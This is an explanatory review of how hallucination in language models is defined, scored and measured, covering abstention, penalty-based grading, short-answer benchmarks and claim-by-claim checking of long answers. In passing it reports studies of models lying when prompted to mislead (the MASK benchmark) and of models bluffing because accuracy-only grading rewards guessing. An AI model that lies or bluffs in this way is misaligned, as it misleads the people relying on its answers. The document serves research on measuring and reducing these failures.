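# Measuring hallucination in language models, and testing what reduces it, on limited compute

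## What hallucination is and how training can change it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its sentences tend to be fluent whether or not they are true. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles, universities (Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT) and years (2002, 2005 and 2007). None of the titles or years was correct; the dissertation dates from 2001. When the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

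That last instruction invited the model to abstain, which means saying it does not know instead of answering. An abstention doesn't help someone who needs the date, but it doesn't mislead them either. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a suite of hallucination tests, put 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia to 13 models, most of them released in 2024. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the questions and answered 32% correctly, while GPT-4o declined 4% and answered 53% correctly. By subtraction, Llama answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4o about 43%. A test that counted only correct answers would rank GPT-4o higher without showing that it also gave far more wrong ones.

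### Errors, outdated answers, slips and lies

Researchers agree on the core of the definition but disagree about most borderline cases. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

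Hallucinations are only one kind of error; a misspelled greeting, for example, is an error but not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word only for plausible falsehoods. Kim and colleagues also require the model to state the falsehood without any sign of doubt, because doubt gives the reader a reason to check. Under their definition, "I am not sure, but maybe 1912" is expressed uncertainty, even when 1912 is wrong.

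Researchers disagree more about outdated answers. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, an example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training text ends in 2023 will name the Tokyo Games, which is now wrong. Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, since the answer agrees with everything the model had access to. They treat a popular misconception learned from the training text the same way, and class both under "factuality", a separate problem with separate remedies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead defines hallucination relative to a reference that the tester names in advance, such as a source document or a dated snapshot of Wikipedia, together with a rule for what happens when sources conflict. By this definition, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination if the reference dates from 2026 but correct if it dates from 2023.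 Testers can avoid most of this disagreement by asking questions whose answers do not change and by dating the reference.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, count a model's answer of 50 to 5+5×5 as a hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, lists logical fallacies as a separate class of hallucination, alongside factual and faithfulness errors. Kalai and colleagues include miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, by what the output implies about the world. Under their definition, a software agent that reports clicking a button that does not exist has hallucinated, while one that describes the page correctly but chooses a poor plan has made a planning error. The narrower definition is more useful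 for comparing training methods, because a method may improve arithmetic without reducing invented facts, and a single score combining both would hide this.

The same false answer can be a lie or a hallucination, depending on what the model believes. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told a small Llama model to lie about the capital of Australia and found candidate answers such as "Sydney" forming in its intermediate layers. A reader who sees only the answer "Sydney" can't tell whether the model was following that instruction or had the fact wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to convince the hearer. By "belief" they mean the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions that put no pressure on it. If the model contradicts that answer under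 a prompt that rewards misleading someone, it has lied. If the neutral answer is false, the model is inaccurate. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

Whichever questions an evaluator chooses, researchers still disagree about whether a bluff counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues exclude cases in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but answers confidently because its training rewarded confidence. They call these incentive errors. Kalai and colleagues treat these same cases as central to why hallucinations persist. An evaluator who sees only the answer cannot tell a mistaken internal picture of the world from a rewarded bluff, and both do the reader the same harm. Measurement therefore has to be based on the output, as is the definition given at the start, which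 depends on what the model presented as fact and whether the reference supports it.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

The invented dissertation titles are extrinsic hallucinations, statements that neither the training data nor real-world evidence supports. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict a text the model was given. In Liu and colleagues' example of an intrinsic hallucination, a news article reports that a company's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but says the company exceeded expectations.

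The terms have an older sense that still causes confusion. In summarization research, "extrinsic" described anything in a summary that a reader could not verify from the source, whether or not it was true. Alansari and Luqman keep this usage. In their example, a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. They class the addition as extrinsic because the reference text lacks it, though they allow that it may be accurate. Bang and colleagues instead compare the model's output with its training data, since most requests to a chatbot now come with no source document. Rates of extrinsic hallucination from a summarization paper and from *HalluLens* therefore measure different things.

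The two types need different tests because they are checked against different evidence. To find an intrinsic hallucination, a checker compares the summary with the article in the prompt and looks for conflicts, which takes no knowledge of the company. To find an extrinsic one, the checker needs an outside record. In principle that record is the training data, but few developers publish theirs, and nobody could read it all. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that nearly every model has trained on it. To test how models respond when their training data has no answer, they also ask about things that do not exist. They shuffle the words of real animal, plant, bacterium and medicine names into new ones such as "Penapis lusitanica", confirm that no database lists them, and ask for a description. Any description is a hallucination, so the model should abstain.

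An answer can be true of the world and still contradict the text the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Training a model to rely on supplied documents may thus improve its summaries without making its answers more accurate when it has no documents, and the reverse can also happen. A claim that a method "reduces hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which type.

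### How a model is made

Developers build a chatbot in stages. The first and by far the longest is pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) prompts the base model of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with "George W. Bush", followed by text about governors, an internet gambling act and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

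Pretraining already creates the conditions for hallucination. A model can learn grammar and spelling from patterns in examples, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the share a base model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the training text is true.

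Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good response, and adjusts the model to make that response more probable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both methods, describes SFT as minimizing the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the example response y after the prompt x. The model learns only from what the examples contain, so it can learn to abstain if they include abstentions, or to sound confident if they all contain confident answers.

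Reinforcement learning trains the model on scores instead of examples. The model writes its own response y to a prompt x, something assigns that response a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most versions also penalize drift from the model as it was before this stage. Jiang and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where r is the reward, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the old model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. What the model learns depends most on where r comes from.

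In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which response people would prefer, and its prediction serves as r. Lambert describes the effect of RLHF as largely one of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to specify. The procedure does not require anyone to check facts. An annotator who does not look up a dissertation title may well prefer a response that supplies one to an admission of ignorance, and the reward model will then learn that preference.

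Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on pairs of better and worse responses. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on learning from unverified rewards, describes it as working directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Standard DPO also doesn't require generating new responses during training, which makes it attractive to a group with little hardware. A program that checks facts, rather than a person, can label the more accurate of two responses as the better one, and DPO will then train the model towards accuracy as that program measures it.

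A factual reward applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, with a program computing r by checking the response against evidence or a known answer. Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a short question, a correct answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one might lose 1 point. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for saying "I don't know", which the experimenter can adjust to control how strongly training encourages abstention.

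People often call training with a factual reward RLHF as well. The habit goes back to early 2023, when, by Lambert's account, interest in post-training was largely about RLHF. But training with a factual reward involves no comparisons between responses and no reward model that approximates human preferences. This difference matters particularly for hallucination, because a factual reward depends on whether a checker accepts a response rather than on whether people like it. A paper that reports a change in hallucination "after RLHF" may have tested either kind of training.

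### Reducing hallucination without training

Several remedies don't change the model's parameters. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Liu and colleagues expect it to help most when a document states the answer, and less when the model has to infer it. A model can also misread a passage, or answer from what it learned in training instead. Prompting changes the instructions, for example by asking the model to abstain when unsure. Decoding, which picks each next token from the model's probabilities, can also be changed, for instance to always pick the most likely token.

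Kim and colleagues use prompting and decoding to diagnose errors. They take a question that the model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and decoding settings, adding no hints. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. About ten paraphrases are enough to give stable labels. When they re-evaluated 14 published mitigation methods on two models, the methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

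Their audit also found that 15% of the 91 papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, most of them (11% of the 91) without trying to ask the question differently. A study of training can omit the same check. If adding "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to the prompt removes as many false answers from the untrained model as a week of fine-tuning does, the fine-tuning has no advantage over the prompt in reducing false answers. A comparison of training methods therefore needs the untrained model with a good prompt as a control.

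### The practical problem

A university laboratory or a small company might have a few GPUs, the processors on which models are trained, and a limited budget for using commercial models through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to each other. It might download a model with public parameters and train it with a method meant to reduce hallucination. It would then want to know whether the trained model hallucinates less than the starting checkpoint (the model before this training), by how much, and what the training made worse.

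The question has to include what the model loses in training, because eliminating hallucination alone is easy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no factual errors. A useful result has to show that the trained model still answers the questions it could answer before, and that it follows instructions, does mathematics and writes code about as well as it did. It also has to show a difference larger than chance would produce, since another sample of questions or another random start to the training would have given somewhat different numbers. Each of these checks uses money or computing time from the same small budget as the training.

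## Scoring short factual answers

The easiest way to measure hallucination on limited compute is to ask short questions that each have one known answer. For example, a tester asks what year Adam Kalai completed his dissertation, compares the reply with 2001, and marks it correct, wrong or abstained. Replies are only a few words long and the tester already has the answers, so even a thousand questions take little compute or grading time. Turning the three counts into a rate is harder.

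### Three rates and a net score

Testers divide the number of wrong answers by one of three totals. *Wrong among all* divides by all questions asked and gives the chance that a question draws a false answer. *Wrong among attempted* divides by the questions the model tried to answer and gives the chance that an attempted answer is false. *Wrong among not correct* divides by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, and gives how often the model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. A fourth measure, the *net score*, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

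Suppose two models, C and D, answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong | 240 | 210 |
| Abstained | 60 | 490 |
| Wrong among all | 24% | 21% |
| Wrong among attempted | 25.5% | 41.2% |
| Wrong among not correct | 80% | 30% |
| Net score | +46 | +9 |

Model D looks better on wrong among all and much better on wrong among not correct, while model C looks better on wrong among attempted and on the net score. A developer could truthfully report a "hallucination rate" of 24%, 25.5% or 80% for model C, so readers can't use the rate to compare models unless the developer gives the denominator.

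Published results show the same reversals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 hard questions from the company Artificial Analysis, defines "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, against 39% for GPT-5, so Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Among the answers graded either correct or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong and 56% of GPT-5's, so the two models were about equally unreliable when they did answer.

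In a study of training, wrong among not correct can fall even when the model gives just as many false answers. If training makes model C abstain on 200 questions that it used to answer correctly, and changes nothing else, this rate falls from 80% to 48%. The model still gives the same 240 false answers and has become less useful. Wrong among all would stay at 24%, and the net score would drop from 46 to 26. Any single rate can mislead in some way, so a study should publish all three counts so that readers can calculate the rate they prefer.

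### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues argue that this practice helps hallucination persist. Their argument covers both pretraining and what developers do afterwards.

In the part about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues relate a model's errors in writing statements to its errors in recognizing true ones. The recognition task is to sort a collection of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors picked at random. Any base model can be used for this, with a statement classed as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff and as false otherwise. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate at sorting, minus two corrections. One correction is the ratio of valid responses to possible errors, which is tiny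 for birthdays because each right date has 364 wrong ones. The other is the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in the text, which pretraining pushes towards zero. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will get close to half of the sorting task wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it produces should be wrong.

This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Pretraining won't produce such a program, because its replies would be very unlike the text that a base model learns to imitate, but post-training could move a model some way in that direction.

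According to Kalai and colleagues, most tests hinder efforts to reduce hallucination because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while abstaining gives it none. Abstaining is never the best policy under this scoring, however unlikely a guess is to be correct. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine graded responses only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

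Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show what accuracy leaves out. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, but all three wrong-answer rates are lower for the newer model, and its net score is higher, at −4 against −51. The comparison is good evidence that accuracy alone misleads, but weaker evidence that grading caused the guessing, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain. The causal claim rests on theory and on the review of ten tests.

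### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to set a confidence threshold t and state it in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves the sign unchanged and gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, which gives the net score again. At t = 0.75 it loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), and at t = 0.9 it loses 9.

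Other researchers write the same rule on a different scale. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. At a threshold of t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The choice of scale doesn't affect the model's decision to answer or abstain, but readers need to account for it when comparing scores across papers.

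Under this rule, models C and D both score worse at t = 0.75 than a model that abstained on everything, which would score 0. Model C scores 700 − 3 × 240 = −20 points and model D scores 300 − 3 × 210 = −330. Model D overtakes model C only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 13 points, a threshold of roughly 93%, and by then both scores are far below zero. This comparison assumes that neither model changes its behaviour as the penalty rises, although the threshold is stated so that models will.

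Several national exams, including India's JEE, penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues also want test instructions to state the threshold, and they want mainstream tests to adopt the rule, not just specialist tests of hallucination. If the threshold t is stated, a single model could do best at every threshold by answering less as t rises. If it is hidden, the best model depends on the penalty the tester chose, and developers will argue about that choice.

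### Whether models follow a stated threshold

So far, models mostly don't abstain more when wrong answers are penalised more heavily. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and found that abstention hardly changed. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 across penalties of 10 points and above, after rescaling for the size of the penalty. Its score rose to −0.09 when the researchers decided for it, counting an answer only if the model's reported confidence was high enough to justify the risk at that penalty. All ten models improved this way, but they still scored below zero, which is what they would have scored by abstaining on every question.

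Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a test under conditions closer to those of a small laboratory, using 12 versions of openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt raised abstention to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by less than one percentage point with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

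Moon also checked individual questions for consistency. A model that abstains from a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer it at 90%, unless the change of prompt has changed its confidence in the answer. In the worst case, 40% of a model's questions showed this inconsistency.

In these results, one line of the prompt changed abstention by 71 points. If a group tests its starting checkpoint with one prompt and its trained model with another, the wording may account for most of the difference it reports. Comparing training methods therefore requires the same prompt for both models, including any explicit offer to abstain.

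Models respond to their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence predicted when Gemma 27B abstained without any stated threshold. The model became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold is low for someone who wants reliable answers, and instructions seem to shift such thresholds only imprecisely. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that training a model to follow any threshold a user states also proved hard in earlier attempts. Applying the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did, is simpler, but Moon found that an external threshold calibrated on TriviaQA did worse on PopQA, at 75%, than offering the model the option to abstain.

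The scoring rule itself is also open to objection. It treats all wrong answers alike, so a date that is off by a day loses as many points as one in the wrong century, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It can also rank a model that answers nothing above most others. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. In an IBM Think article, Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, warns against applying the idea to pretraining, where a lighter penalty for "I don't know" might damage the model in ways nobody can yet predict.

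Penalties are still a valid way of scoring, but a model may fail to follow an instruction that states a threshold. A study should therefore check whether the model's abstention rate changes with the threshold before drawing conclusions from the score.

### How testers build the questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 with 4,326 questions. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. The writers also had to find questions that OpenAI's models at the time sometimes got wrong. A language model reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then grades the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2025, researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, which cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, evened out the topics and dealt with questions whose sources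 disagreed.

Jackson and colleagues automated most of the question writing. A program built on GPT-5 drew questions from authoritative sources across 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than the subject. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several developers to make sure the questions were hard enough.

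A model taking the test has no web search or other tools. It is told to give only the answer, and to admit not knowing rather than get it wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies, because it agreed with human graders better than the others Jackson and colleagues tried. All model graders make some errors, though. It uses four grades instead of three. If the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, then "28.0" is wrong but "25" is partially correct. Partially correct answers count neither for nor against a model in the net score, but they are included in the denominator of wrong among not correct.

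Some of the grading rules affect what the test counts as a hallucination. One example given to the grader is a question about which philosopher first proposed a certain thought experiment. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. A model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader should mark this as not attempted, even though the reply includes the right name. This rule separates expressed uncertainty from confident error, as most researchers say they want. It also makes a model trained to hedge appear to abstain more, so anyone comparing two sets of results needs to know how each grader handled hedged answers.

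SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong, so neither measures how often a model misleads people in ordinary use. They are better suited to comparing models.

Hard questions can also be a poor choice for a group that trains small models. If the starting checkpoint answers almost nothing correctly, its score has little room to fall, so the test cannot show whether training destroyed knowledge. When Moon's models had to answer every question from TriviaQA and PopQA, they got between 35% and 61% right, so their scores could clearly rise or fall. Moon also drew the PopQA questions evenly from ten bands of popularity, so that obscure and famous subjects carried equal weight.

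### Label errors, saturation and contamination

OpenAI had a third person answer a sample of SimpleQA questions and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. On those questions, the grader marks a correct answer as a hallucination. This hardly matters for o4-mini, which got 75% of the questions wrong, but for a model that gets 5% wrong, bad labels could account for more than half of its apparent errors. Label quality therefore matters more as models improve, and when comparing two good models.

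A test is saturated when models answer so much of it correctly that it no longer distinguishes between them. Kalai and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that some models came close to 100% on SimpleQA. They did not specify whether those models could search the web, which would make it a test of retrieval rather than memory. According to the news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, saturation has already led Artificial Analysis to drop three tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding from its main index of model ability and add *AA-Omniscience* among their replacements. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a penalty for wrong answers in prominent rankings.

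*AA-Omniscience* was also revised. At its launch in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the saturated questions. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone. Removing 200 questions that Model C answered correctly, for example, raises its wrong among all from 24% to 30% and lowers its net score from 46 to 32.5, although the model is the same. Its wrong among not correct stays at 80%. Comparing models across versions of a test therefore requires rerunning both on the same questions.

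On version 1.1, as of October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. As with models C and D, the order depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Together with its net score, this implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, so around 69% of its responses that are not correct are false statements. For Gemini 4 Argon that share is 4%, the lowest of any model. But Argon is not in the top three on net score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

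Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall a test answer without knowing any more about the subject, and its hallucination rate will look too low. Artificial Analysis guards against this by publishing only 600 of its original 6,000 questions. Models trained on the public questions should do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the two sets of net scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower, so there is no sign of widespread contamination. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models range from very weak to very strong and any two reasonable tests would put them in much the same order. An average over 86 models also wouldn't reveal a single developer who had trained on the public questions.

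The close agreement is still useful for a small group, because the 600 free questions give nearly the same overall result as the private set. Jackson and colleagues caution that there are too few public questions to give reliable results within a single field.

A group that does its own training also has to watch for contamination from its own data. Moon could check for it because the models' developers had released their post-training data. Moon found 86 overlapping questions, and removing them changed none of the main conclusions. Outsiders can't make this check when a developer publishes only the model's parameters. Comparing a trained model with its own starting checkpoint still offers some protection, since both carry any earlier contamination. The new training examples could add more, but the group can search those itself.

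### What short questions miss

Short questions are easy to grade because each asks for a single fact, but much of what people ask calls for longer answers. A biography, for example, may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. Kalai and colleagues note that their framework could count a whole biography as an error if it contained one falsehood, but that it would be more natural to count the errors. In a longer answer, a model can also abstain by omitting facts it is likely to get wrong, and three-way grades don't record this. Because short questions come without a source document, they test only extrinsic hallucination.

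Another gap is language, since every question in the original *AA-Omniscience* is in English and many of its sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Researchers have only recently begun to build hallucination tests for Bengali, the sixth most spoken language in the world. There is reason to expect worse results outside English. If base models tend to get facts wrong when those facts appear only once in the training text, they should make the most errors about people and places that English-language writers rarely mention. A group whose users write in Bengali needs test questions in Bengali, about the things those users ask about.

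Overall scores can also mislead about specialist fields. In the first *AA-Omniscience* results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A laboratory that wants a reliable medical assistant should therefore write or collect a few hundred medical questions with checked answers, and keep them out of its training data.

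## Checking long answers claim by claim

To grade a biography or a page of medical advice, testers split it into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and look for evidence on each one. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose a tester asks a model for a short biography of Elsa Tornvall, a botanist invented for this example. The model writes:

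> Elsa Tornvall was a Swedish botanist born in Uppsala in 1871. She studied alpine mosses and published her first catalogue of them in 1902. It is still the most beautiful book on the subject. She later taught at Lund, where she retired in 1936.

1. Generate the response. The tester keeps the prompt and the length limit the same for every model, because both affect how many claims a model makes.
2. Extract the atomic claims. A language model splits the first sentence into four: Tornvall was Swedish, she was a botanist, she was born in Uppsala, and she was born in 1871. It also replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone. The whole paragraph yields nine claims.
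3. Discard what nobody can check. The beauty of the catalogue is a matter of opinion, which leaves eight claims.
4. Retrieve evidence. A program searches for each claim. Suppose it finds one encyclopedia entry on Tornvall, which agrees with the biography except that it dates the first catalogue to 1905 and doesn't mention her retirement.
5. Judge each claim. The judge, which is the model or program that decides whether a claim is correct, compares each claim with the entry. The entry supports six claims, contradicts the date of the catalogue and gives no evidence about the retirement.
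6. Aggregate the verdicts. Six of the eight claims have support, so factual precision is 75%.

The 75% depends on how claims are extracted and counted, as well as on the text. If the extractor kept the first sentence whole, it would produce five checkable claims, three of them supported, and the score would be 60%. A tester who left out claims without evidence, instead of counting them as unsupported, would get six out of seven, or 86%.

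Testers also combine scores across responses in different ways. If one response makes two claims, both supported, and another makes 20, ten of them supported, averaging the two precisions (100% and 50%) gives 75%, while pooling the claims gives 12 out of 22, or 55%. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to use the same extractor, judge and counting rules for both, and should publish the individual claims and verdicts so that others can recount them.

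### From FActScore to its successors

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with FActScore, which they used on biographies. A response, or even a single sentence, can mix true and false facts, so FActScore checks each atomic claim separately against Wikipedia. The ChatGPT of that time scored 58% for factual precision, a figure that is now only of historical interest.

Relying on Wikipedia limits a test to subjects that Wikipedia covers well. In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues used web search instead in a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). They also released LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, covering 38 topics. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of long answers, a model in SAFE writes a search query for each claim and receives short excerpts from web pages. After five such searches,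 it decides whether the results support the claim.

Excerpts are usually enough to check a fact that an encyclopedia states plainly, but not one in a footnote or table of a long document. For example, SAFE rejected a claim about how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks affect a rare decay, because the excerpts showed only that the cited article was a general review of the subject. The judge that Fan and colleagues built fetched the article itself, found the relevant discussion and accepted the claim.

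VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could prove or disprove. FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as verifiable, which suits biographies but not answers that mix facts with advice, opinion and hypothetical examples. VeriScore extracts claims sentence by sentence, using the whole response as context to resolve pronouns, and then runs one search per claim.

Checking claims this carefully is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, so VeriScore makes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds. Checking 500 responses from each of two models, one at a time, would take about 28 hours. VeriFastScore instead trains one model to read the response together with the search results and return all the claims and verdicts at once.

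In the judge built by Fan and colleagues, a model plans the searches for each claim and stops once the evidence seems sufficient, or after five rounds at most. Each round returns five candidate sources, and the program typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It passes only the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, to the judge. Checking ten responses containing about 120 claims cost roughly $0.11 in search fees, plus the cost of the model calls. The total was about a third of what an OpenAI model with its own web search cost for the same job. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and check the claims in the same ten responses by hand.

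Studies that report VeriScore results may have used different judges. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs VeriScore with GPT-5, which was released the year after VeriScore. If its scores differ from those in a 2024 paper, the cause could be the judge rather than the models being tested.

LongFact's questions also become less useful as models improve. Fan and colleagues note that hallucination rates on LongFact have fallen to around 1% for models in the GPT-5 family, even without web search. They attribute such results partly to topics that are extensively documented on the web. A small open model may still make many errors on LongFact, so a group should test its starting checkpoint on the questions before ruling them out.

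### How a model gains precision by saying less

A model that writes only "Elsa Tornvall was a botanist" has a factual precision of 100%. To reward coverage as well, Wei and colleagues proposed a measure called F1 at K, which VeriScore also uses. Let N be the number of checkable claims in a response, S the number with support, and K the number of correct claims that a good answer should contain. Then

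precision P = S/N, recall R = min(S/K, 1), and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an almost empty answer scores low even if its precision is perfect. The Tornvall biography has a precision of 0.75. If K is 10, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. The one-claim answer has a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

Suppose a group trains a model to hallucinate less, and the model's average response changes as shown in the table below. For simplicity, the table treats the average as a single response.

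| | Starting checkpoint | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 30 | 10 |
| Supported | 24 | 9 |
| Unsupported | 6 | 1 |
| Factual precision | 80% | 90% |
| F1 at K = 20 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| F1 at K = 8 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Precision alone makes the training look like a success. The reader sees five fewer unsupported claims but also 15 fewer correct ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the reader needs. F1 doesn't settle the question, because the trained model scores higher when K is 10 or less and lower when K is 11 or more. Researchers could pick the winner by choosing K after seeing the results, so they should fix K beforehand and also show the scores for a few other values.

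The recall term, which *Only Say What You Know* calls "helpfulness", is also cruder than that name suggests, because it only counts correct claims. Ten correct facts about Tornvall's childhood count as much as ten about her work, even if the question was about mosses. Correct claims beyond K don't increase recall.

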